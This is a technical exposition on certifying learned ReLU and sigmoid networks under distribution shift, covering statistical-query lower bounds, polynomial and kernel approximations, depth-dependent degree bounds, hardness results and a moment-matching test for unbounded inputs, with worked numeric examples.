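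The condition is restrictive in practice. If a = b = 1 and there are 1,000 coordinates, log₂ d is about 10, so ε can be as small as about 0.1. With a million coordinates, the limit is about 0.05. Reaching 0.01 would take 2¹⁰⁰ coordinates, or about 10³⁰. Adding coordinates allows a smaller ε only because it raises the number of steps that counts as polynomial, not because it makes the neuron easier to learn.

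### Learning or certifying?

Learning a ReLU seems to take time exponential in 1/ε even without a certificate. Goel and colleagues needed time 2^O(1/ε) · poly(d) to learn one from a single distribution on the sphere with arbitrary labels. They left open whether a better dependence on ε was possible, and later lower bounds suggest that it can't improve much, at least for a broad family of algorithms.

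These bounds apply to statistical query algorithms, which never see individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, such as the label times the first coordinate (suitably scaled and clipped), and receives a number within τ of the average of q over the distribution. An adversary may choose the error within the tolerance τ. With real data, one could answer a query by averaging q over roughly 1/τ² examples, so a very small tolerance corresponds to a very large sample.

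Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020), in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, studied inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution with arbitrary labels. They proved that any statistical-query algorithm whose mean squared error comes within ε of the best ReLU's needs at least

d^(c/ε^c′) queries of tolerance d^(−c/ε^c′)

for some positive constants c and c′, as long as ε is not smaller than a certain power of 1/d. This roughly means a running time of d raised to a power of 1/ε. The best known algorithm has a running time of the same form, though possibly with a different power. Earlier evidence had ruled out only times below d^(c·log(1/ε)), which left room for a far faster algorithm.

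In their proof, the labels depend on a hidden direction v. In a simple version of the idea, the label is 1 when |v·x| exceeds 0.674 and −1 otherwise, which splits Gaussian inputs into two equal halves. The average label is 0, and by symmetry so is the average of the label times any single coordinate, so neither average reveals anything about v. But the ReLU max(0, v·x) tends to be larger where the label is 1, and a suitable multiple of it has a mean squared error of about 0.89, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. A learner that comes close to the best ReLU must therefore discover something about v, which requires looking at products of two coordinates. There are about d²/2 such products.

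Diakonikolas and colleagues let the labels change sign at more values of v·x, chosen so that products of fewer than k coordinates give the learner no information. The number of products to search then grows like dᵏ. The best ReLU's advantage over a constant answer shrinks as k grows, but slowly enough that the learner must still find it when ε is small.

*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If the tolerance is d^(−(1/ε)^b), the learner needs at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries, for some constants b, c > 0. The paper also proves lower bounds for every other non-polynomial activation, including the sigmoid. The sigmoid bound is consistent with the polynomial-time result for sigmoids because that result requires inputs from a ball of fixed radius, while a Gaussian input in d dimensions has length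 about √d.

Because of the same mismatch, the ReLU bound does not apply directly to the ball, but it does after rescaling. Dividing all inputs and labels by 2√d puts nearly all the inputs in the unit ball, leaves each ReLU's weight vector unchanged, and reduces every root-mean-square error by the same factor. The bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues holds for errors as small as some power of 1/d, where it is exponential in a power of d. The rescaled error ε is still a power of 1/d, so the number of queries is exponential in some power of 1/ε. That power may be less than 1, the power in 2^O(1/ε).

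*The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) shows that, for yes-or-no functions under Gaussian inputs, polynomial regression is essentially optimal among statistical-query learners that tolerate arbitrary labels. If every polynomial that approximates the class well on average has degree at least ℓ, any such learner has complexity of at least about d^ℓ, where d is the input dimension. Polynomial regression matches this bound up to a constant factor in the exponent. The techniques extend to functions with numerical outputs.

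Statistical queries cover most known methods of supervised learning, including local search and methods based on moments or eigenvalues. An exception is Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations exactly. With noiseless labels, it can learn certain functions that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can. Such algebraic methods usually fail when labels are arbitrary, so the bounds are strong evidence that this problem is hard, but not a proof for all algorithms.

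The exponential running time seems to come from learning. In step 3 of the algorithm, before comparing the two sets of inputs, the learner looks for a predictor whose training error is within about ε of opt, which is the task the lower bounds cover. The matrix test adds running time of the same kind. This doesn't settle whether every TDS learner needs exponential time, because without any shift the definition requires only an error of 3·opt + ε.

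The running time depends heavily on the error target. Let opt be the mean squared error of the best neuron, without the root. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that, under Gaussian inputs, an error of a constant times opt, plus ε, is achievable in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. An error of (1 + γ)·opt + ε, which is a compromise between that target and opt + ε, takes time polynomial in 1/ε and in d raised to a power of 1/γ. If a ReLU generates the labels exactly, opt is 0 and the targets are the same. The computationally hard part is matching the best neuron closely when no neuron fits well.

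### Why the test labels need a bound

A ReLU raises a second difficulty, which more computing time would not solve. Its output has no upper limit, so a rare input can have an enormous label and still agree perfectly with some neuron in the class. In the example mentioned in the first section, this makes certification impossible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state the example for linear functions and note that it also works for ReLUs.

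Choose a unit vector w, a number Y and a tiny probability p, and let s = √(Y/p). The example uses three distributions:

- D₁ always produces the input 0 with the label 0.
- D₂ does the same with probability 1 − p. With probability p it produces the input s·w with the label s.
- D₃ also does the same with probability 1 − p. With probability p it produces the input s·w with the label 0.

The training distribution is D₁, and the test distribution is either D₂ or D₃. The average squared test label is p·s² = Y under D₂ and 0 under D₃, so both satisfy an assumption that this second moment is at most Y. The neuron max(0, w·x) gives 0 at the origin and s at the rare input, so it fits D₁ and D₂ perfectly. The neuron max(0, −w·x) gives 0 at both points, so it fits D₁ and D₃ perfectly. In both cases opt = λ = 0, and the learner's guarantee is a test error of at most ε.

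With m test inputs, the chance of seeing the rare one is at most m·p. For Y = 1 and p = 1/1,000,000, the rare input lies at distance 1,000 from the origin and has a label of 1,000 or 0. A learner with 1,000 test inputs will miss it at least 99.9% of the time. When it does, the data look the same as if there were no shift, so by completeness the learner must accept with high probability.

Let b be the prediction at the rare input. The mean squared error is at least p·(s − b)² under D₂ and at least p·b² under D₃. The larger of these bounds is smallest at b = s/2, where both equal p·s²/4 = Y/4. So in at least one of the two cases, the root-mean-square error is at least √Y/2, which is 0.5 when Y = 1. More test inputs do not help, because we can choose a smaller p, and a larger s to keep p·s² = Y, so that the sample is again likely to miss the rare input.

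The formal statement applies to any learner with a finite sample and a failure probability below 1/4. It gives the unavoidable excess error as Y/4, but the definition measures error with a square root, so the bound should be the square root of that, √Y/2. For Y = 100, the printed bound would be 25, even though a predictor that always outputs 0 has a root-mean-square error of at most 10.

The construction fails for a network of sigmoids with weight bound W, because the network's output never exceeds W. If W = 2, no such network can output a value near 1,000, so the rare label of 1,000 would count towards λ and the learner would not have guaranteed a small error. With a ReLU, λ stays at zero despite the huge label.

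### A slightly stronger assumption

Under D₂ the fourth moment of the labels is p·s⁴ = Y²/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. A bound on the fourth moment would therefore have ruled the example out for small p. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that any moment above the second is enough. More generally, they assume that

E[y²·g(|y|)] ≤ Y

for both training and test labels, where g is a positive function that increases without limit. Taking g(t) = t² gives a bound on the fourth moment.

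The repair is to clip the labels to the range from −M to M, where M is chosen so that g(M) = Y/ε², and to run the existing algorithm on the clipped labels. Clipping changes only labels with |y| > M, and for those g(|y|) is at least g(M). Hence

E[(y − clipped y)²] ≤ E[y²·g(|y|)] / g(M) ≤ Y / (Y/ε²) = ε²

so clipping moves the root-mean-square error of any predictor by at most ε. The inputs stay the same, which preserves completeness. The bound on the test error picks up one ε for the predictor itself, one for opt and two for λ, which is a sum of two errors. With the ε that the algorithm already allowed, this makes 5ε. (The paper's corollary says 4ε, a difference that a slightly smaller ε absorbs.)

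The number of reference samples in the kernel algorithm grows as M⁴, and M depends on which moment the developer assumes is bounded. If the fourth moment is at most 1, then M = 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, M is 100, which multiplies the number of samples by 10⁸ compared with labels between −1 and 1. M is far larger if the developer bounds only a moment just above the second. With g(t) = t^0.1, an ε of 0.1 requires M = 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

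None of this is necessary for risk scores between 0 and 1. If the city data instead recorded the cost of each collision, a few very expensive collisions might dominate the average, and the developer would have to make an assumption about suburban costs without having seen any.

### Learning a neuron robustly, without a test

Another line of work tries to make the neuron withstand a shift, so that the learner has nothing to reject. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for a broad class of activations. The learner receives labelled examples from a reference distribution and no data from the shifted one. It looks for a neuron that performs well on a target distribution, which is an unfavourable perturbation of the reference distribution. It needs on the order of d/ε² examples, up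 to logarithmic factors, and its error on the target distribution is at most a constant times opt, plus ε, where opt now refers to the target distribution. The result was new even for a ReLU with Gaussian inputs and perfect labels.

The method requires much less computation than the certificate, partly because its target is a constant times opt, the easier of the targets that Diakonikolas and colleagues distinguish. If the constant were 10 and the best neuron had a mean squared error of 0.01, the guarantee would be 0.1. That is a root-mean-square error of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the best neuron.

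The robust guarantee also depends on assumptions about the target distribution that the learner cannot check. The shift must be of a kind the method allows for, and the shifted inputs must satisfy certain regularity conditions. If horses are slightly more common in the suburbs than in the city, a robust neuron may be the better choice, since a TDS learner might reject the suburban data over a harmless difference. If the suburbs are full of scenes that the city data never contained, the robust guarantee no longer applies, and the developer gets no warning. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the examples come in groups and the neuron should do well on the least favourable mixture of them. Its guarantee also covers only the shifts that the developer has allowed for in advance.

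## Certifying deeper networks

Adding layers to a network lets it represent more functions, which can lower opt and λ and therefore the error bound that holds when the algorithm accepts. It also makes certification require more samples and computation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues run the same algorithm at every depth. Only the approximating polynomial changes, along with the degree ℓ, the bounds A and B, and the number of samples. They construct this polynomial in two ways, one for arbitrary Lipschitz activations and one for sigmoids.

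### One polynomial for the whole network

Move the input by a small vector u and follow the change through the layers. Each of the k rows of A₁ has length at most 1, so each first-layer value changes by at most |u|, and the vector of all k values changes by at most √k·|u|. The activation multiplies a change by at most L. The next weight matrix multiplies it by at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most W. These two steps happen t − 1 times, so the output changes by at most Λ|u|, where

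Λ = √k·(WL)ᵗ⁻¹

The argument only needs W to limit each layer's weights separately, and W has that meaning from here on. If W limited the total across layers, the layers would have to split it. With L = 1 and a total of 2, for example, four layers would multiply a change in the input by at most (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the added depth would make the network flatter.

The network depends on x only through the k first-layer values. It is therefore a function on a space of at most k dimensions, however many coordinates x has. For such functions there is a several-variable version of Jackson's theorem, which Newman and Shapiro published in 1964. Suppose a function on the unit ball in k dimensions changes by at most ω(s) between points no more than s apart. Then for every ℓ, some polynomial of degree ℓ stays within c·ω(k/ℓ) of the function, where c is a constant. Shrinking a ball of radius R to the unit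 ball multiplies the Lipschitz constant by R, so here ω(s) is at most ΛRs and the error is at most cΛRk/ℓ. Setting this equal to ε gives

ℓ = c·(WL)ᵗ⁻¹·R·k√k/ε

For a single ReLU this is the familiar degree of order R/ε.

The first-layer width k enters the bound twice, through Λ and through the dimension of the space. The widths of later layers do not appear, because W already limits what those layers can do. A second layer of a million neurons gets the same bound as one of ten if the weights have the same sum.

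We can avoid the factor √k by tracking the largest change in any single neuron instead of the length of the vector of changes. This change is at most |u| in the first layer, and each later layer multiplies it by at most WL, so Λ = (WL)ᵗ⁻¹ also works.

The table uses the published bound, with WL = 2, k = 10, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and every unspecified constant set to one. It shows how the bound grows, but the true values could be larger or smaller.

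| Depth t | Lipschitz constant Λ | Degree ℓ | Digits in (k + ℓ)ˡ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | about 630 | about 1,800 |
| 3 | 12.6 | about 1,260 | about 3,900 |
| 5 | 50.6 | about 5,060 | about 19,000 |
| 10 | 1,619 | about 162,000 | about 840,000 |

The last column matters because the bound on B is (k + ℓ) to a power proportional to ℓ. For a single neuron it was only 2 to such a power, but a polynomial in several variables can have larger coefficients. With C and δ fixed, the running time is at most a polynomial in d and M times

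2^(c·k√k·(WL)ᵗ⁻¹·R/ε)

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The time is exponential in 1/ε at every depth. When WL exceeds 1, it is also doubly exponential in depth, since depth appears in an exponent inside the exponent. With WL = 2, one more layer doubles the degree and so roughly squares this factor, which is also the effect of halving ε.

When WL is at most 1, (WL)ᵗ⁻¹ is also at most 1, so the required degree does not grow with depth. With WL = 1, the degree in the example would be about 320 at every depth. With WL = 1/2 and a depth of 10, the network is easy to certify because it is almost constant. Its Λ is about 0.006, so its output varies by less than 0.013 over the unit ball.

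### Could a better polynomial help?

At depth 2, a polynomial of lower degree is enough. Goel and colleagues approximate each ReLU separately by a polynomial in one variable and add the results. An error of ε/W per neuron is small enough, so the degree is of order WLR/ε. In the example, the degree is 20 instead of 630, again with the constant set to one. In their setting, W is at most √k, and ordinary learning takes time 2^O(√k/ε) multiplied by a polynomial in d. The certificate can use the same polynomials.

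This approach takes much more computation with each added layer, because substituting one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees. If each layer needs a degree of order 1/ε, two hidden layers need about 1/ε² and three need about 1/ε³. Goel and colleagues' bound for deeper ReLU networks has this form in the exponent. Approximating the whole network at once keeps the dependence on ε at 1/ε.

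No choice of polynomial avoids exponential growth of the degree with depth, at least for general Lipschitz activations. Consider a network with one neuron per layer, the activation min(u, 1 − u), and a weight of 2 after each activation. Each layer applies the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as u goes from 1/2 to 1. The map has one peak, and each further application doubles the number of peaks between 0 and 1. A network of depth 10 applies the map nine times, so it has 256 peaks and crosses the height 1/2 exactly 512 times. A polynomial that stays within 0.1 of the network must also cross that height at least 512 times. A nonconstant polynomial can't take the same value more times than its degree, so the degree must be at least 512, and every further layer doubles this bound.

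The general bound also uses little of the network's structure. The learner works without being given the activation, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that each neuron may have a different one. The polynomial would work equally well for any other function of k directions with the same Lipschitz constant. To improve on this bound, an approximation has to exploit the particular activation.

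### One polynomial per layer

Sigmoids are a good candidate because polynomials of low degree approximate them closely. Following Goel and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues replace all the sigmoids in a layer with the same polynomial in one variable:

p₁(x) = A₁x, and then pᵢ(x) = Aᵢqᵢ₋₁(pᵢ₋₁(x)) for i = 2, …, t

Suppose each polynomial is within η of the sigmoid on the interval where it is used. If the inputs to one layer of neurons are off by at most e, the inputs to the next are off by at most W(e + η), because the sigmoid is 1-Lipschitz. The first layer's inputs are exact, so the error of the output is at most

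η·(W + W² + … + Wᵗ⁻¹)

For W = 2 and depth 3, this is 6η. Choosing η = ε/(2W)ᵗ keeps the total below ε whenever W is at least 1. This η is tiny for a deep network, but the degree depends only on its logarithm, which grows in proportion to t.

The degree also depends on the interval. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a result from *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) that a polynomial of degree of order r·log(r/η) approximates the sigmoid to within η on the interval from −r to r. In the first layer, r = R because the weight vectors have length at most 1, so the first polynomial has a degree of order R·t·log(RW/ε).

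In later layers R plays no role. A sigmoid outputs a number between 0 and 1, however large its input, so the inputs to the next layer are at most W in absolute value. Approximation errors can push them slightly higher, and an interval from −2W to 2W leaves enough room. Each of the remaining t − 2 polynomials then has a degree of order W·t·log(W/ε). Multiplying all the degrees gives, in the form that the paper prints,

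ℓ = O(R·log R·Wᵗ⁻²·(t·log(W/ε))ᵗ⁻¹)

The factor log R would make this zero at R = 1, so for small R one should use the product of the separate degrees instead.

The degree is nearly linear in R because only the first polynomial has to cover the radius. With an unbounded activation such as the ReLU, every layer's interval could grow with R, and composing the polynomials could introduce a factor of Rᵗ⁻¹ into the degree. For R = 10 and a depth of 5, that factor is 10,000 instead of 10. Goel and colleagues treated the radius as a constant, so they did not need this refinement.

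As with one hidden layer, the width k does not appear in the bound.

### The composed kernel

The learner also needs a kernel that can represent the composed polynomial with a short coefficient vector. Chandrasekaran and colleagues build one by composing the polynomial kernel with itself. Starting from K₀(x, z) = x·z, they define

Kᵢ = 1 + Kᵢ₋₁ + Kᵢ₋₁² + …

where the last power is the degree of the i-th polynomial. For two polynomials of degree 3, an inner product of 0.5 gives K₁ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, and then K₂ = 1 + 1.875 + 1.875² + 1.875³, or about 13. These few operations replace an inner product over all the features of a polynomial of degree 9.

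The features behind K₂ are products of the features behind K₁, so they follow the structure of the network. Suppose the input to a neuron is the inner product of a coefficient vector v with the features of one level. The n-th power of this input is then an inner product with features of the next level, and the new coefficient vector has length |v|ⁿ. The squared length after applying a whole polynomial follows from the same sum as for one hidden layer, with v in place of w. Adding up the neurons multiplies the length by at most W. Repeating the argument layer by layer bounds B without counting coordinates or neurons.

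The drawback is a larger A. On the unit ball, the composed kernel for two polynomials of degree 3 reaches 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85, while the ordinary kernel of degree 9 reaches 10. In general, A is at most 2R to the power 2ᵗ·ℓ, and the running time depends directly on A.

For fixed R, W, C, δ and depth t, the running time is a polynomial in d and M times 2 raised to a power proportional to (log(1/ε))ᵗ⁻¹. At depth 2 this factor is a power of 1/ε, as before. At depth 3 it is 1/ε raised to a multiple of log(1/ε). This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but much more slowly than an exponential. At ε = 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is about 10, so with constants set to one, the exponents of 2 at depths 2, 3 and 4 are roughly 10, 100 and 1,000. The exponent for a single ReLU is 1/ε, which is also 1,000, so at this accuracy the smooth activation of a depth-4 sigmoid network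 no longer gives it an advantage.

Composition can even give a higher degree than the general method. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a sigmoid network with W = 8 has WL = 2 and the table above applies to it. At depth 3 and ε = 0.1, the composed polynomial has a degree of about 1,380, close to the table's 1,260. At ε = 0.001, its degree is about 5,800, compared with 126,000 for the general method. But at depth 5 and ε = 0.1, the composed degree is about 118 million and the general one is 5,060. At that depth, composition gives the lower degree only if ε is below about one hundred-millionth. These comparisons again set the constants to one and use natural logarithms. The learner can always use whichever polynomial has the lower degree.

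### Hardness with two hidden layers

The lower bounds for a single ReLU left open whether certification must be as slow as learning, because they concern labels that no neuron fits well. When the labels are exact, meaning some network in the class labels the city scenes perfectly, any certifying learner is also an ordinary learner. Suppose the learner receives more city scenes, without their scores, instead of the suburban ones. The distribution has not shifted, so the learner must accept with high probability. Both opt and λ are 0, so its predictor has an error of at most ε. Certification is therefore at least as hard as learning from exact labels.

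Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved such a hardness result for ReLU networks of depth 3 with Gaussian inputs. The number of neurons and the size of the weights may grow polynomially in d. To reach a mean squared error that shrinks as a power of 1/d, a statistical-query algorithm needs either more queries than any polynomial in d or a tolerance smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in d.

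Their proof starts from parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of the coordinates in some hidden set are positive. Statistical-query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn these from random strings of bits, and one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute them on such strings. Feeding the sign of each coordinate into such a layer would give a hard network for Gaussian inputs, but a ReLU network is continuous and can't compute signs exactly. It has to approximate them with steep ramps, which give wrong values near zero, so Chen and colleagues suppress the output when some coordinate is close to zero.

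Anyone with examples of a parity function can then produce examples of the corresponding network by attaching the given signs to random Gaussian magnitudes and computing the new label from the old label and the magnitudes. A learner for the networks would therefore also learn parities. This translation needs one extra hidden layer, compared with two in an earlier construction by Daniely and Vardi.

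Parities alone do not rule out every algorithm, because Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from exact labels. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which assumes that a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding is hard. In this problem, an algorithm receives random vectors and their inner products with a secret vector, with each product reduced modulo some number and then rounded. A polynomial-time learner for depth-3 ReLU networks would give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. Under other standard cryptographic assumptions, even a learner that chooses its own inputs and sees their exact labels cannot efficiently learn all ReLU networks of some constant depth. Paying for scores on specially designed scenes would therefore not remove the developer's difficulty in the worst case.

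These results extend beyond Gaussian inputs to other symmetric distributions with independent coordinates, as long as the coordinates are not too concentrated near zero. One example is the uniform distribution on a cube, which is bounded and hypercontractive, so it meets the certificate's conditions, with a radius that grows as √d. The hard networks use biases, which are constants added inside the neurons, but an extra input coordinate that always equals 1 has the same effect. If the assumption about learning with rounding holds, no algorithm can certify depth-3 ReLU networks in time polynomial in d, k, W, R, M and 1/ε together.

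Large weights can make even networks with one hidden layer hard to learn. Livni and colleagues show, under a different complexity assumption, that sigmoid and ReLU networks are hard to learn when the weight bound grows in proportion to d, even if the number of neurons grows arbitrarily slowly. Their result allows arbitrary input distributions and concerns yes-or-no labels. It is compatible with the polynomial-time certificate for sigmoids because the certificate result fixes both the radius and the length of the first-layer weight vectors. Livni and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for constant weight bounds and fixed depth.

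### Learning with few directions

The hardness results have little bearing on networks whose size and weights stay fixed as d grows. For these networks, the main obstacle is finding the k directions on which the network depends. A developer who knew these directions could divide the k-dimensional ball into cells so small that the network varies by at most ε in each. The developer could then predict the average label in each cell and check that no cell receives a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs. For the depth-10 network in the table, about 10⁵⁰ cells would be enough. That is still far too many to be practical, but another layer would multiply the number of cells by only 2¹⁰, whereas it squares the bound for the polynomial method. The doubly exponential bound therefore comes from approximating by polynomials without knowing the directions.

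*Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the directions when inputs are Gaussian and labels are exact. It learns ReLU networks of any depth in time roughly d² multiplied by a function of the network's other parameters and ε. Earlier algorithms for three or more layers took time exponential in d even when those parameters were constant.

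The algorithm keeps only the examples with unusually large labels. A network without biases outputs 0 at the origin, so if its Lipschitz constant is Λ, an output above Λ√(2k) requires an input whose component in the k relevant dimensions has a squared length above 2k, twice the average. The remaining examples are therefore stretched in some relevant direction but look like ordinary Gaussian inputs in the irrelevant ones. An eigenvector calculation on their covariance matrix finds this direction. Finding the other relevant directions requires repeated filtering, which takes up most of the proof. The algorithm then searches a grid of networks in the small space it has found.

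When the product of the weight matrices' norms is constant, the function of the other parameters is exponential in k³S²/ε² + kS³, where S is the total number of hidden neurons and ε is now the mean squared error. With constants set to one, the exponent is about 4 billion for k = 10, S = 20 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

This algorithm does not contradict the hardness results because, as Chen and colleagues explain, it handles only networks without biases, and the number of neurons in the hard networks grows with d. Appending a constant coordinate to the inputs to simulate biases does not help, because the inputs would no longer be Gaussian.

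Some dependence on Λ is necessary if the error is to be small relative to the size of the labels. Chen, Klivans and Meka illustrate this with a network of three neurons. Their printed weights do not cancel as intended, but the following version does:

F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + Λx₂) + ReLU(3x₁ + Λx₂) − 2·ReLU(2x₁ + Λx₂)

When the three arguments have the same sign, F is 0. With Λ = 1,000, that happens for all but about 1 in 1,600 Gaussian inputs, yet F equals 1 at (1, −0.002). A learner with a few hundred examples would probably see only zeros. Distribution shift increases the danger, since every test input could lie in the thin region where F is nonzero. A certificate for steep networks therefore needs such detailed tests.

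The more recent *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) removes the dependence on the total number of neurons. It covers all Lipschitz functions that depend on only a few directions and scale in proportion to their input, including Lipschitz ReLU networks of any depth without biases. As in the certificate, only the number of relevant directions and the Lipschitz constant matter, so later layers can be arbitrarily wide. The complexity is still exponential in the parameters other than d.

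### One hidden layer in polynomial time

Even for one hidden layer, it was long unknown whether any algorithm could learn sums of ReLUs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) settled this for networks whose output weights are all positive. Earlier algorithms took time that grew faster than any polynomial in k or 1/ε, or made strong assumptions about the weight vectors.

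The algorithm first subtracts the linear part of the network, which leaves a sum of absolute values |w·x|. It then averages the labels multiplied by high-degree polynomials in the inputs to estimate a matrix in which each neuron has the weight |w·v|²ᵖ, where v is a random probe vector. A large p magnifies small differences in alignment, so if v is even moderately better aligned with one neuron than with the others, that neuron dominates the matrix and its direction appears as the top eigenvector. Repeating this with many probes gives a list of rough candidate directions. The algorithm repeatedly refines the candidates, discards those that match no neuron, and merges near-duplicates. A naive version of the estimate would need more than polynomially many samples, which the algorithm avoids by using probe vectors with complex-valued entries.

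Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, obtained essentially the same result in the same month. Zheng also allows arbitrary labels, but the guarantee then includes the squared distance between the average label and the best network, multiplied by C·k³·log^(9/2)(2k/ε) for some constant C. With C = 1, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 9 million. The bound is therefore informative only when a network fits the average label almost perfectly, whereas the certificate multiplies opt by 3 when there is no distribution shift.

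When the output weights have both signs, the fastest known algorithm takes time (dk/ε)^O(k). According to Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, it remains open whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for such networks without biases. Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist if the networks may have biases and the labels contain a little random noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption about noisy linear equations, that learning these networks is hard even when the noise shrinks as a power of 1/d.

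## Certifying networks when the training inputs are unbounded

The certificates so far require training inputs that lie in a ball, and the running time rises steeply with the ball's radius. For many natural distributions, no such ball exists. The standard example is the Gaussian, whose d coordinates each independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its inputs have length about √d, so a ball of radius 2√d would contain nearly all of them. But the degree of the approximating polynomial is proportional to the radius, so the running time would be exponential in √d even for a single ReLU.

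Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, whose running time is polynomial in d when the network's shape and the accuracy are fixed. It uses the fact that a network depends on x only through its k first-layer values. Let Px be the part of x that lies in the space spanned by the rows of A₁, which has at most k dimensions. For Gaussian inputs, Px has length about √k. With 10,000 coordinates and k = 10, a typical input has length about 100, but Px has length about 3. The polynomial therefore has to be accurate only where |Px| ≤ R, for a radius R that does not depend on d. Because the space spanned by the rows of A₁ is unknown, the algorithm has to test the inputs in all directions.

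### How fast the tails must fall

The algorithm needs training inputs that are rarely far from the origin in any direction. A distribution is strictly sub-exponential with parameter γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1, if some constant C > 0 satisfies

Pr[|w·x| > r] ≤ exp(−C·r^(1+γ))

for every vector w of length 1 and every r ≥ 0. The Gaussian meets this condition with γ = 1 and C = 1/2. A distribution whose tails fall like exp(−r) would have γ = 0, which the definition excludes. The difference is large far from the origin. At r = 10, exp(−r) is about 1 in 22,000, while a Gaussian coordinate exceeds 10 in absolute value with probability of about 10⁻²³.

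Light tails matter because a polynomial that approximates the network uniformly on a ball can have a huge error outside it. Every non-constant polynomial has this problem, because it goes to infinity in some direction while the output of a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network stays between −W and W. For example, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 14 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, but is about 50 million at 2.

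There is a limit to this growth. If a polynomial is bounded on the ball, its coefficients cannot be arbitrarily large, and outside the ball no term grows faster than the ℓ-th power of the distance. For a network whose output in the ball is bounded by a constant, this gives

|p(x)| ≤ (kℓ)^(cℓ) · |Px|^ℓ whenever |Px| ≥ R

for some constant c. So the approximation is useful only if inputs outside the ball are rare enough to outweigh values of this size. For the training inputs, this is an assumption. For the test inputs, the learner has to check something.

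### The moment-matching test

A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, such as E[x₁²x₃], which has degree 3. Let ε′ = ε/11 and j = 2·log(2M/ε′). The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs.
2. Compute every moment of the test inputs up to degree 2ℓ or 2j, whichever is larger.
3. Reject if any of them differs from the same moment of the training distribution by more than a tolerance Δ.
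4. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p̂ of degree at most ℓ to the training examples by least squares, with every coefficient between −B and B.
5. Accept, and output p̂ clipped to the range from −M to M.

For a standard Gaussian, the training moments in step 3 are known exactly. For other distributions, the learner can estimate them from training inputs.

Suppose that the city scenes are Gaussian, while 1% of the suburban scenes lie at distance 10 from the origin along some direction w. The tenth moment along w is 945 for the city scenes but at least 0.01 · 10¹⁰, or 100 million, for the suburban scenes. The learner does not know w, but (w·x)¹⁰ expands into a weighted sum of products of ten coordinates, and the averages of these products are the degree-10 moments. If all of these moments matched closely, the average of (w·x)¹⁰ would too, so at least one of them must differ greatly between the city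 and the suburbs.

### From matched moments to an error bound

As before, let f* be the network that achieves λ, and let p* be the polynomial that approximates f* in the ball. The proof has to bound the distance between the learner's predictor and f* on test inputs.

The proof first bounds the share of test inputs with |Px| > R, where p* may be useless. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average a exceeds b with probability at most a/b. Applied to |Px|²ʲ, this shows that the share is at most the average of |Px|²ʲ divided by R²ʲ. This average is a combination of moments of degree at most 2j, so the matched moments keep it close to its value on the training distribution. With one relevant direction, Gaussian training inputs and R = 5, the second moment gives a bound of 1/25, and the tenth gives 945/5¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The proof takes j of order log(M/ε) and R at least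 of order k·j, which makes the share negligible. Two functions clipped to the range from −M to M never differ by more than 2M, so the inputs outside the ball add at most 4M² times their share to the mean squared difference.

What remains is the distance between p̂ and p* on test inputs. This is where polynomials are convenient, because the square of their difference is again a polynomial. Suppose the difference is 1 + 2x₁x₂. Its square is 1 + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁²x₂², so its average depends only on two moments. If each of them differs between city and suburbs by at most 0.01, the mean squared difference changes by at most 0.08. In general, the difference between two polynomials of degree ℓ has about d^ℓ terms, with coefficients of at most 2B. Its square then has about d^(2ℓ) terms with coefficients of at most 4B², so the mean squared difference changes by at most

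4B² · d^(2ℓ) · Δ

Chandrasekaran and colleagues take this fact, the transfer lemma, from Klivans and colleagues (2024). Because step 4 limits every coefficient to B, the learner can compare moments by their difference rather than by the ratio that the kernel algorithm used.

The transfer lemma moves the problem to the training distribution, and from there the argument is the same as for the kernel algorithm, with one difference. The polynomials that approximate f* and the best training network must now be accurate on average over all training inputs, including those outside the ball. Clipping can't help here, because a clipped polynomial is no longer a polynomial and the transfer lemma would not apply to it. The proof has to use the light tails instead. The total error bound is then opt + λ + 3ε + 11ε′, which is opt + λ + 4ε. (The theorem allows 5ε.)

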